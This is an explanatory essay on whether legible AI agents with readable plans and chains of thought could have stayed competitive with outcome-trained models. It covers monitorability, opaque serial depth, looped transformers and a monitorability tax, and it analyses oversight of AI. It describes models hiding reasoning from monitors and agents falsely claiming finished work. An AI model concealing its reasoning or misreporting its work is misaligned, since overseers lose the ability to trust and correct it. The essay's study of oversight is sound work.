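# Could legible AI agents have been kept competitive through research or policy?

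## What legible agents are and why they were thought safer

A legible AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and keeps its goal, plan and reasoning in ordinary text, which a person can read without special tools. Such agents spread in 2022 and 2023, when programmers began to wrap large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in software that called them repeatedly. In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that these agents were far less likely than others to escape human control, and that researchers should concentrate on building them. But from late 2024, the strongest agents were produced by training that rewards a model for reaching the right result, regardless of how it gets there. Whether research or policy could have kept legible agents competitive depends partly on what these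 agents were and how good the case for their safety was.

### From language model to agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A small program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, so the text grows one token at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, mostly by having the model predict the next token in a huge amount of human writing. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so the model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless someone puts it back into the text. The model computes each token's probability through a long series of arithmetic operations that nobody can understand just by reading them.

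A model can, however, use the text itself as scratch paper. It solves harder problems if the prompt includes worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces that instruction to a May 2022 paper. The model then writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. *ReAct* (2022) applied this idea to agents. If *A* is the set of actions open to an agent, such as running a search, *ReAct* enlarges it to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, so the agent can also write down a thought as one of its actions. The method relied mainly on prompting. People typed their own thoughts above the actions they took, and the model continued in the same manner.

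Ordinary software, which engineers call the scaffold, prompts the model, stores what the model writes and runs the tools. A language agent is a model plus a scaffold that calls it repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, is a simple example. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces its instructions, which require the model to fill in fields for its thoughts, reasoning, plan and self-criticism before it names a command. The scaffold then carries out the command. Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT* describes a run in which the program was asked to invent a recipe for some upcoming event. The model's first "thought" was to search for events, and in the "reasoning" field it wrote that a suitable event would help in finding a relevant recipe.

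*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) described the most elaborate of the early designs, and the one Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mainly had in mind. Twenty-five agents, all running on the model gpt3.5-turbo, lived in Smallville, a simulated village in the style of a computer game. Each agent began as a paragraph of English giving its occupation, relationships and character. Everything it observed afterwards went into a "memory stream", a dated list of sentences. The list soon grew too long to fit into a prompt, so the scaffold scored each memory for recency, importance (rated by the model from 1 to 10) and relevance to the current situation, added the three scores together and passed the top-scoring memories to the model. Two or three times a game day, it also prompted the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, and stored these with references to the supporting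 memories.

Plans were also text. Park and colleagues found that, without a plan, a model asked every half hour what a character should do next would have him eat lunch at 12, 12:30 and 1. So the scaffold had the model outline each day and then break the outline into stretches of five to fifteen minutes.

In one turn of the loop, at 4:56 on a February afternoon, the scaffold recorded that John Lin, a pharmacist, had seen his son Eddy out walking. It fetched John's memories of Eddy, who was writing a piece of music for a class and liked to walk while thinking about it. It put these into a prompt with John's description and the time, and asked the model whether John should react. The model's reply was that John might ask about the composition. The scaffold then rewrote John's plan from that moment on and prompted the model for his opening line. That line entered Eddy's memory as an observation,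 which started the same process for Eddy.

Anyone could look up why John spoke to Eddy, and the hundred people who rated the agents' behaviour for Park and colleagues could consult everything in an agent's memory stream. This was a designed agent in a strict sense, because a scaffold that Park and colleagues laid out by hand, rather than training on task success, determined where its goals and plans fit.

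### The argument for safety

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini asked how likely humans are to lose control of an artificial general intelligence, by which they meant an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They claimed that language agents reduce three familiar problems that might make such a system go wrong.

The first problem is reward misspecification. In reinforcement learning, a mathematical function scores a system's actions, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. If the function doesn't match the designer's intention, the system can learn the wrong behaviour. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. Another system, which earned points for hitting targets along a boat-race course, learned to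 circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. With a language agent, nobody has to write the function. The designer writes "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model has learned enough common sense from human writing to distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it over.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right, because training is often consistent with several goals. One system learned to open chests with keys in an environment that had many chests and few keys. When it was moved to an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them as though they were valuable in themselves. Another learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, but when it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a designer can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters, and that a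 model like GPT-4 readily treats a key as a means to opening a chest.

A language agent is easier to interpret because its goal and plan are stored in a file that an overseer can read. A weaker AI system could also scan the file automatically and stop the agent if its plan involved seizing power. The two philosophers grant that the model writing the plan remains opaque, but they point out that a human planner's neurons are opaque too, and people still explain and predict one another by their reasons. The argument requires only that the agents behave as if they had beliefs and desires, not that they really have them.

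The third argument seems to me-proof in a way the first two are not.

The argument from readability is stronger than the two about goals. An agent's behavior depends on its underlying model as well as on the goals written in its file, and developers train models with mathematical functions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves list, as a case of reward misspecification, the tendency of models trained on human ratings to tell users what they want to hear. Smallville's agents showed a harmless effect of training when they spoke too formally, which Park and colleagues attributed to the training of the underlying model. Written goals therefore move much of the problem from the agent to the model. The problem may well be smaller there, since the model learned from human writing, but it does not go away.

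Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a version of this worry, in which a very advanced model has goals of its own and slips them into the plans it writes. They answered that nobody tells the model that its output drives an agent, that its weights do not change while the agent runs, and that anyone could read a scheme it stored in the agent's memory. They added that a second model could grade every plan for danger before the agent acted. To the finding that models sometimes write reasoning that omits what swayed their answer, they replied that the experimenters had planted a bias in the prompt, and that they themselves could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first of those replies is weak, because an agent that reads other people's messages and web pages will constantly meet slanted text. An early reader of the version they entered in an essay contest raised the more basic question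 of how much of what a planner believes and wants can be captured in text.

They quantified the benefit using a 2021 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the danger into a series of propositions, each conditional on the ones before it. Multiplying their probabilities gives the risk of catastrophe once general AI exists.

| Proposition | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
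|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform similarly | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that set off power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

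The large reductions cut the risk two-hundredfold and the modest ones about fivefold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini endorse an estimate in between, a roughly tenfold reduction. They offer the figures as illustrations and say that they find precise probabilities hard to assign. The sizes of the cuts are not based on experiments. The figures also include a judgement that people will widely use language agents. Even the first proposition compares systems that "perform similarly", so a safe design that performed much worse would do little to lower its probability.

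Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore end their paper by urging developers who invest in agents to put each additional investment in capabilities into language agents instead of agents trained by reinforcement learning. They concede that building no agents at all may be safer still. As a cautious route, they suggest keeping the model at about the level of GPT-4 and improving the memory, tools and speed of the system around it. They expected language agents to perform better as well, but allowed that reinforcement learning might do better on tasks that call for know-how, and would attract investment if it did.

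### What changed in 2024 and 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to make better use of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes sixteen attempts at each question, and a program checks the final answers. Each attempt's value is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes attempts with positive values more likely. If four of the sixteen are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training also rewarded answers that set their reasoning apart between markers, but it did not judge the reasoning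 itself, whereas process supervision would have. Over the course of this outcome training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Agents followed within months. OpenAI's deep research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, learned to plan its own steps through reinforcement learning on whole browsing tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*. Another model graded the responses against known answers or written criteria, according to *Deep research*, the system's safety documentation. Planning, which in Smallville had been a series of prompts in the scaffold, was now largely in the weights. Agents still needed a scaffold to run the tools, but it could be very thin. To compare models on software repair, SWE-bench runs each of them in a bare loop with no special structure, although its full leaderboard also admits more elaborate systems. Training agents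 this way weakened the 2023 argument in two ways. A reward function again shaped the agent's behaviour, and nobody could any longer assume that the model had no information about its role as an agent, because it had been trained as one.

Written reasoning survived all this as a by-product of outcome training, which kept the chain of thought because it helped the model reach right answers. Rewarding right answers does not require that a person can follow the text. DeepSeek's first model, trained on outcomes alone, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released version, the company added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of performance, an early and small case of a monitorability tax. OpenAI wrote that a hidden chain of thought could let overseers watch for signs of manipulation, assuming the reasoning is legible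 and faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer. It kept the raw text from users, partly for competitive reasons. In Smallville, the scaffold fed the written plan back into every later decision, which gave the plan a fixed role, whereas the role of an outcome-trained model's reasoning depends on what training happens to produce.

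## What "kept competitive" means

By 2025, a person could read the thinking of both designed agents, such as those in Smallville, and outcome-trained agents that still wrote out their reasoning, such as OpenAI's deep research. Keeping legible agents competitive could have meant preserving either kind. To keep designed agents at the frontier, developers would have had to do without outcome training on whole tasks, or find something that worked as well. To keep outcome-trained agents readable, they could have continued to reward results, as long as the model still had to reason in text that people understand.

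### Why an outcome-trained model writes anything down

The reason is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layers below. The computation runs up the stack once for each token. A result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only as a written token, which goes in at the bottom on the next run. So a long enough chain of reasoning steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among others, calls this the necessity to think out loud. People can usually follow the written reasoning because the model learned to write from human text.

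Models also tend to write out reasoning they could have done without writing, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity. Necessity gives better protection, because training can remove a habit, but a model that needs the text to solve a problem can't drop it until someone makes the model larger or changes its design. Even necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, so a model might write down the harmless steps and do the incriminating ones internally.

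A designed agent is therefore legible because of software that somebody wrote, while an outcome-trained agent is legible because the network can compute only a limited amount between tokens. Developers can lose the second kind of legibility unintentionally by building bigger models.

### Five hard cases

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for written reasoning to be useful to an overseer. The model must need it for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must be faithful, a monitor using it must catch harmful behaviour, and it must show something the agent's actions don't. Text can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so it can be hard to say whether an agent is legible.

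An agent's English plan may not drive its actions. The agent may write the plan to justify a decision already made inside the network, or it may need to produce text to compute even though the words don't describe the computation. A tester can alter or delete the text and see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the plan isn't driving the action, however clear the English. This can happen in designed agents too, because a scaffold can ensure that the model receives the plan but can't make the model follow it.

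Complete faithfulness is too strict a standard, though. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, requires only that an observer can predict the behaviour in question from the text. Its score multiplies the share of real cases the observer catches by the share of innocent cases it clears, so random guessing scores 0.25 and perfect monitoring scores 1. An incomplete account that reveals cheating does well on this measure. The text was least reliable where misbehaviour took little thought. For example, some agents whose tools had failed claimed to have finished the job, with no sign in their reasoning that they were about to lie.

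Legibility depends on the reader. Here an agent counts as legible even if only its developer can read its reasoning, because the developer can still catch it misbehaving. Guan and colleagues point out that a faithful text in French is useless to a monitor that knows no French. They also note that Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models gave outside programmers only summaries of their reasoning. Developers have fair reasons to withhold the raw text, because rivals can train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Korbak and colleagues add that publishing it could push developers to make it look safe, which might make it useless as evidence. Withholding it does make the developer's claims harder to check. One remedy is to give selected outsiders access, and Davies and Bearman report that developers have already given METR, a non-profit evaluator, raw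 chains of thought on agreed terms.

**Compressed or odd English.** *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* gives "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" as an example of worrying text. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report a readability score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which a language model would assign after calibration against human ratings. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) pairs legibility with coverage, meaning whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer, because fluent prose can leave out a necessary step. Strange wording lowers Guan and colleagues' measure only if it hides something a monitor needs. This case is therefore a matter of degree, and a private shorthand that a monitor can still decode is monitorable without being fully legible.

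A coding agent built as a scaffold around an outcome-trained model may keep its to-do list in a plain text file and look much like Auto-GPT. But it is not a designed agent, because outcome training has shaped how the model uses the list. The file is also more like the agent's other outputs than like its reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that monitors did moderately well when they saw only tool calls and final answers, and significantly better when they saw only the chain of thought. They did not test plan files separately, but an English plan file is probably a poor substitute for the reasoning behind it.

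A **looped transformer** feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before it writes the next token. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used this method in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that the model's work in those repeats does not appear in the text it writes. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that ordinary layers also compute in hidden states between tokens, and that a bigger model has the same effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is, in principle, no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once.

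The relevant measure is therefore how much a model can compute in sequence before it has to write something readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest such computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

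That is reassuring about Astra and less so about its successors. A developer might be able to increase the number of loops after training with little extra work, whereas nobody can deepen an ordinary transformer that way. Nobody knows whether hundreds of loops would be useful at the frontier, and experts disagree on a limit. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites researcher Fabien Roger's proposal to count a model as still relying on text if it does no more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through words. GPT-3 did about 400 per token, so the proposal would allow about 250 passes of that depth. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute objects that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low.

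Any such limit also needs a rule for what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a relative of Google's Gemma 4 models, refines a stretch of text over many rounds instead of writing it one token at a time. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque depth is at most 28.6 times the corresponding Gemma model's if the drafts between rounds are not readable, and 1.1 times if they are.

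*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts an intermediate output as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, if its possible values are still the tokens learned then, and if nobody has altered the model to treat those tokens as a code for some other kind of data. A developer can apply this rule before training starts, from the design and the training recipe. However, the rule ignores later garbling, so a model whose reasoning has turned to nonsense under outcome training still passes. Judging legibility therefore requires both a depth limit and a readability score, and a looped transformer with few loops and clear text still counts as legible.

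### The tax, the lag and the ceiling

Keeping any kind of legibility may require more computing power or reduce capability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses "monitorability tax" for both. A small model that thinks for longer can match a large model that thinks briefly. The small model is easier to monitor, and the tax is the extra computing power it needs. Elsewhere, the tax is the slight loss of capability that a developer accepts for a more monitorable model. Both measure the same gap, the first at equal performance and the second at roughly equal computing power.

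Equal performance gives the cleaner definition. Let C_best be the lowest cost at which any design reaches a given level of performance, and C_legible the lowest cost at which a legible one does. The tax is

t = C_legible / C_best − 1

t is 0 if the legible design costs the same and 1 if it costs twice as much. The extra cost may come from training, which the developer pays for once, or from use, which customers pay for with every task. In the second case customers may also wait longer, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't include that delay.

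Competitors often care more about time. Suppose the best design reaches some level today, and the legible design needs 1 + t times as much effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods. If effective compute doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. Setting that factor equal to 1 + t and solving for m gives the lag:

lag = d × log2(1 + t)

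| Cost of the legible design relative to the best | t | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.1 | 0.14 d |
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 0.58 d |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 d |
| 3 times | 2 | 1.6 d |
| 10 times | 9 | 3.3 d |

Because of the logarithm, even a large tax can mean a modest delay when compute is growing fast. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less compute. If that held at the frontier, a developer that refused any looping would face a t between 1 and 9, or a lag of 1 to 3.3 doublings. The studies used models far smaller than frontier ones, so these figures illustrate the formula but are a weak guide to the real tax.

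The formula assumes that the tax is the same multiple at every level of performance, that d is constant, that performance depends only on effective compute, and that the legible developer's budget is as large as the leader's. A developer with a bigger budget can stay ahead despite the tax, for example if t is 1 and it has three times its nearest rival's compute. The formula also assumes that new methods help both designs equally, and I would trust this assumption least if most researchers were working on the opaque design. If 1 + t itself doubles every k months, the lag grows by d/k months every month. The legible design then advances at half the frontier's pace if k is twice d, and not at all if k equals d.

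A ceiling is a level of performance that the legible design cannot exceed, however much is spent on it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini came close to describing one when they allowed that reinforcement learning might do better at tasks that call for know-how. If nobody can put a skill into instructions, longer prompts and more calls to the model may never supply it. A comparison at one budget can't distinguish a tax from a ceiling, because the legible design does worse in both cases. As spending rises, the legible design keeps improving under a constant tax but stays some distance behind, whereas at a ceiling it levels off. A better underlying model may raise the ceiling by supplying the missing skill, but until that happens no budget or subsidy closes the gap.

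### Four premises

The claim that legible designs could have stayed at the frontier rests on four premises:

1. Some legible design came close enough to the best one, at a cost a developer could bear.
2. The leading developers would have borne that cost.
3. Their rivals would have done the same, or could not have overtaken them.
4. Outsiders could have checked who was complying.

If the tax is close to zero, the other three premises are easy to meet. The leaders give up almost nothing, rivals gain almost nothing by switching to opaque models, and checking matters less because there is little reason to cheat. But developers would also have to know that the tax was small, because a developer that suspects opaque designs are better has a reason to try them. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* argues that nobody can know the size of the tax until opaque models overtake readable ones. Its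 author asked an informal group of safety researchers to guess how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time of artificial general intelligence. The median guess was ten times, with huge variance. The author guessed that coordination would fail somewhere above a threefold advantage, which is a lag of 1.6 doublings in the table.

In that policy report, *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue that the remedy depends on how large the tax is relative to the benefit to society. Voluntary agreements might be enough if the tax is small, while a larger one would call for national rules or a treaty. Everyone might gain from readable models, but each company fears being the only one to bear the tax. Davies and Bearman find the same hesitation among American developers. The third premise avoids this problem, because a leader whose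 advantage exceeds the lag doesn't need its rivals' cooperation, or any checks on them, until the advantage runs out.

How easily outsiders could check compliance depends largely on the kind of legibility required. Anyone can inspect a published scaffold, but a rule favouring designed agents would also require proof that nobody had rewarded the underlying model for success on whole tasks, and the finished agent's files would not settle that. Outcome-trained agents with readable reasoning offer more to inspect. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that outsiders could verify opaque depth without seeing the design, through interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers. It also recommends checking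 unreleased models as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, since a company could otherwise avoid the checks by keeping its opaque models in-house.

The premises don't specify how long the arrangement has to last. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes a few extra years of insight as valuable, because researchers could study the better-understood systems or use them for safety work. But if the agreement then collapsed, developers would use their accumulated computing power on the designs they had avoided. If t is 9, they could gain more than three doublings almost at once. The author was undecided but leaned towards preserving readable reasoning.

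### Three dates of choice

In 2023, keeping legible agents competitive meant keeping designed agents competitive. The leading general-purpose agents were language models in scaffolds, so the legible design was also the best one and t was zero by definition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini asked for a decision about the next round of investment. Nobody could yet measure how much performance that decision would sacrifice, because the outcome-trained agents needed for the comparison didn't exist.

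From late 2024 through 2025 they did, and a developer that wanted designed agents at the frontier would have had to give up a method that was clearly working. Keeping the new agents readable seemed to require a much smaller sacrifice. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at its current scale had not materially reduced monitorability, although it had checked only two training runs. So the best models were, for the moment, also fairly readable, and this second kind of legibility did little to make them less competitive. In July, Korbak and colleagues had recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. This would have been a small commitment for companies, but it might have been enough at the time.

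By 2026, a developer that insisted on legible models could fall behind. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day Astra's release began, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that preserving monitorability remains a core goal of the company's research. Pachocki expected the decline to continue for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture, so banning looping alone might not have stopped it. A developer that insisted on Sol's level of readability would have had to hold back its most capable model or find a way to retrain it. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind was reporting that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was harder to monitor than earlier ones.

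## Whether designed agents could have matched outcome-trained ones

Designed agents gave an overseer more to read than any other kind of legible agent, but they were also the hardest to keep at the frontier. People were already arguing about how hard it would be in the summer of 2023, before anyone had built the outcome-trained agents that could settle the question. By early 2025 there was enough evidence to judge most of the forecasts.

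### The dispute of 2023

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent training models on human ratings, made the optimistic case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). The post was mainly about whether evaluators should publish what they learn about models, but part of his answer was that better language agents are good for safety. He meant agents made of many model calls, each with a task that people understand and a result that people can read. At every step, the agent pursues its goal by taking actions that the model predicts people would approve of. If more of the agent's ability comes from the scaffold connecting these calls, a weaker model can reach the same overall level of ability, and he thought a weaker model was less likely to deceive its trainers.

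Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments under Christiano's post. He wrote that Auto-GPT did not work, and that he knew of no task, except contrived ones, on which handing sub-problems to separate processes beat a good prompt. His best guess was that the fastest path to language agents was to "just do more end-to-end training on complicated environments", that is, to train the whole system on outcomes, and that this would produce nothing easy to audit. He also expected chains of thought to become less faithful as models improved.

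Christiano replied that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than the difference human ratings had made. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap answer, its answer after a chain of thought and its answer with tools would keep widening. He gave a 50% chance of large gains from splitting up problems so that each model call sees only its own part. He also predicted that models trained end to end would continue to reason in steps that people can follow, at least superficially.

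He was less committed to designed agents than this may suggest. He guessed that human-level AI relying on chain of thought alone would not be competitive, and he wanted to improve such AI by rewarding steps that an overseer approved of. He also advised against trying to improve safety by speeding up work on language agents, because researchers interested only in capability would find the same improvements anyway.

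Another commenter cited Voyager, a scaffolded agent that played Minecraft decently. Its designers had removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that the parts mattered. The commenter granted that end-to-end training could do better, but argued that it was expensive, so on many tasks somebody would get passable results from an ugly scaffold first. Habryka replied that if OpenAI cared about such a task, it would probably do a lot of reinforcement learning and then add a little scaffolding that hardly mattered.

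### A norm, and the bitter lesson

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about AI strategy, proposed a rule that same year. He thought a system built from language models might be agent-like because the model is imitating an agent it has read about, because training selected for agency, or because a programmer wrote a goal into the scaffold. He expected imitation to produce few competent agents. Selection frightened him because people would not understand the goals of the agents it produced. People can read a scaffolded agent's thoughts and rewrite its goals, so he wanted agency to come only from the scaffold, as far as possible. Under this rule, developers could still train models to give helpful, truthful answers to particular requests, but not to be effective at large undertakings in the world. He was wary even of trying many scaffolds on one narrow set of tasks and keeping the best, because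 the winner might pursue those tasks in ways that its messages did not show.

Cotton-Barratt thought a norm against selecting for agency might be politically achievable, because scaffolding was "a pretty good substitute" for what the norm would forbid. The norm's political prospects therefore depended on how well scaffolds performed. Christiano doubted that a ban on reinforcement learning would hold, since people can also optimise against a measure by planning or repeated trials, and detecting that would require monitoring every use of AI.

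Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gave a well-known reason to expect scaffolds to fall behind. It argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps for a while, but in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and a method that simply uses it overtakes theirs. A hand-built scaffold contains human knowledge of this kind. For example, Smallville's agents planned their day before acting because a person designed them to.

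Cotton-Barratt took the worry seriously and had three main replies. First, readable designs can use more computation too, for example if language models propose readable scaffolds and a developer searches among them. Such a search might even be efficient, because language already contains a good deal of knowledge about which structures work. But searching for the scaffold that scores best is itself selection, so a developer would have had to keep the search broad to avoid breaking his rule. Second, if early agents are readable and people value that, researchers can insist on keeping it and accept some loss of efficiency, known as a monitorability tax. Third, if the parts of a system develop a more compact language among themselves, people can build tools to translate it. Translation would help with messages between parts, but it would not reveal what goes on inside a single model, where outcome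 training makes its changes.

### The scores

DeepSeek provided a fairly clean comparison of training methods, because it trained several models from one base. DeepSeek-V3 received conventional training, first imitating good answers and then learning from preferences. R1-Zero received only outcome training, while R1 received a mixture in which outcome training was the main method for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* compares these models with leading American ones on benchmarks including MATH-500, a mathematics test like the AIME; Codeforces, a rating from programming contests; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair.

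| Model and date of version | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3% | 74.6% | 759 | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 16.0% | 78.3% | 717 | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 39.2% | 90.2% | 1134 | 42.0% |
| o1, December 2024 | 79.2% | 96.4% | 2061 | 48.9% |
| R1-Zero, January 2025 | 77.9% | 95.9% | 1444 | 43.2% |
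| R1, January 2025 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 2029 | 49.2% |

R1 scored twice as high on AIME as V3, which started from the same base. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records that the first version of DeepSeek's paper gave R1-Zero a lower score of 71.0%, but the gap with V3 is large on either figure.

In software repair, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which *DeepSeek-R1* treats as a non-reasoning model, got the highest score. DeepSeek ran that test, SWE-bench Verified, inside Agentless, an open-source scaffold written by hand. In January 2025, an ordinary model in a designed scaffold could still match the first outcome-trained models at practical programming. DeepSeek attributed this to having done little reinforcement learning on software tests, because they take a long time to run. The parity was short-lived. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming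 with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that an early version of o3, o1's successor, trained with much more computing power, beat o1 on SWE-bench Verified by 22.8 points.

The mathematics scores in the table come from models working without an elaborate scaffold, so they may understate what designed agents could do. DeepSeek tried the simplest scaffold, which asks a model the same question many times and returns the most common answer. With 64 attempts per question, GPT-4o's AIME score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. Sixteen attempts by GPT-4o use about 11,400 tokens, more than R1's average, and voting among them barely improved its score. Voting doesn't help when a model usually makes the same mistake, because that mistake is then the most common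 answer.

OpenAI tested a much more elaborate scaffold when it entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The model underneath was o1 with further outcome training on programming, so this was not a designed agent, but the experiment shows how much hand-built strategy can add to a given model. Engineers split each problem into its scored subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each. The model also wrote generators of test inputs and programs to check that the inputs were valid. The scaffold ran every program on 256 inputs, grouped together those that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups using a learned score and the test results, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI's tests on Codeforces contests separate the contributions:

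| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, model alone | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full hand-built strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version, no hand-built strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

These ratings come from harder contests than the ones DeepSeek used, so o1's rating differs between the two tables. The scaffold added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, and 285 came from the crudest step, discarding programs that had visibly failed. More outcome training then put o3 510 points above the scaffolded system. If the ratings work as they do in chess, a player with that advantage should win about 95% of the time.

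At the olympiad, the scaffolded system scored 213 points out of 600, against an average of 156 if it had submitted 50 programs at random. When OpenAI later lifted the limit of 50 submissions and counted all 10,000 programs, the score was 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The model had written good enough programs, but the scaffold's selection method had missed them. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems, with about a thousand samples per problem and no division into subtasks. It submitted the 50 programs on which the model had spent the most computation, and scored 396. When a solution was hard to check, o3 had learned to write a second one that was slow but simple and compare the results, whereas OpenAI's engineers had built checks into the earlier system's scaffold.

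### Grading the forecasts

Christiano's claim that end-to-end optimisation would make at most marginal differences proved wrong for mathematics and competitive programming within about eighteen months. His bet that gaps would widen held up better, since chain of thought and tools matter far more now than in 2023, but outcome training produced much of the widening. He was also largely right that models trained this way would still reason in steps people can follow. The test o3 wrote for itself is a short, ordinary Python program, and R1-Zero's mixture of languages was untidy but not a private code. The olympiad results are some evidence against splitting up problems, since o3 did better on whole problems than o1-ioi did on subtasks, although a contest problem is too small to test the idea properly.

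Habryka was right about the fastest path and about thin scaffolds, but his prediction that the results would be hard to audit took longer to come true. OpenAI's agents remained fairly monitorable through 2025 and did not clearly become less so until GPT-6 Astra. The commenter who expected ugly scaffolds to get there first was also right, but the lead lasted only months. The hand-built strategy of 2024 put o1-ioi ahead of OpenAI's other models until o3.

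Cotton-Barratt's norm is harder to assess because it might not have stopped the surprising training of R1-Zero. That model learned from questions with checkable answers, and a developer could fairly have called this training a model to answer truthfully. The norm would more clearly have forbidden the next step, training agents on whole browsing or programming tasks. Its effect on competitiveness should therefore be measured on agent tasks, where the gap between designed and outcome-trained agents was small in January 2025 and large soon afterwards.

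### Why outcome training gained so much

Outcome training has to start with a model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek's model scored 15.6% on AIME before outcome training. If every question were equally hard, sixteen attempts at a question would include at least one success 93% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true share is lower, but the model would still have had plenty of successes to learn from. DeepSeek attributes this starting ability to the large amount of mathematics and code in the model's original training text.

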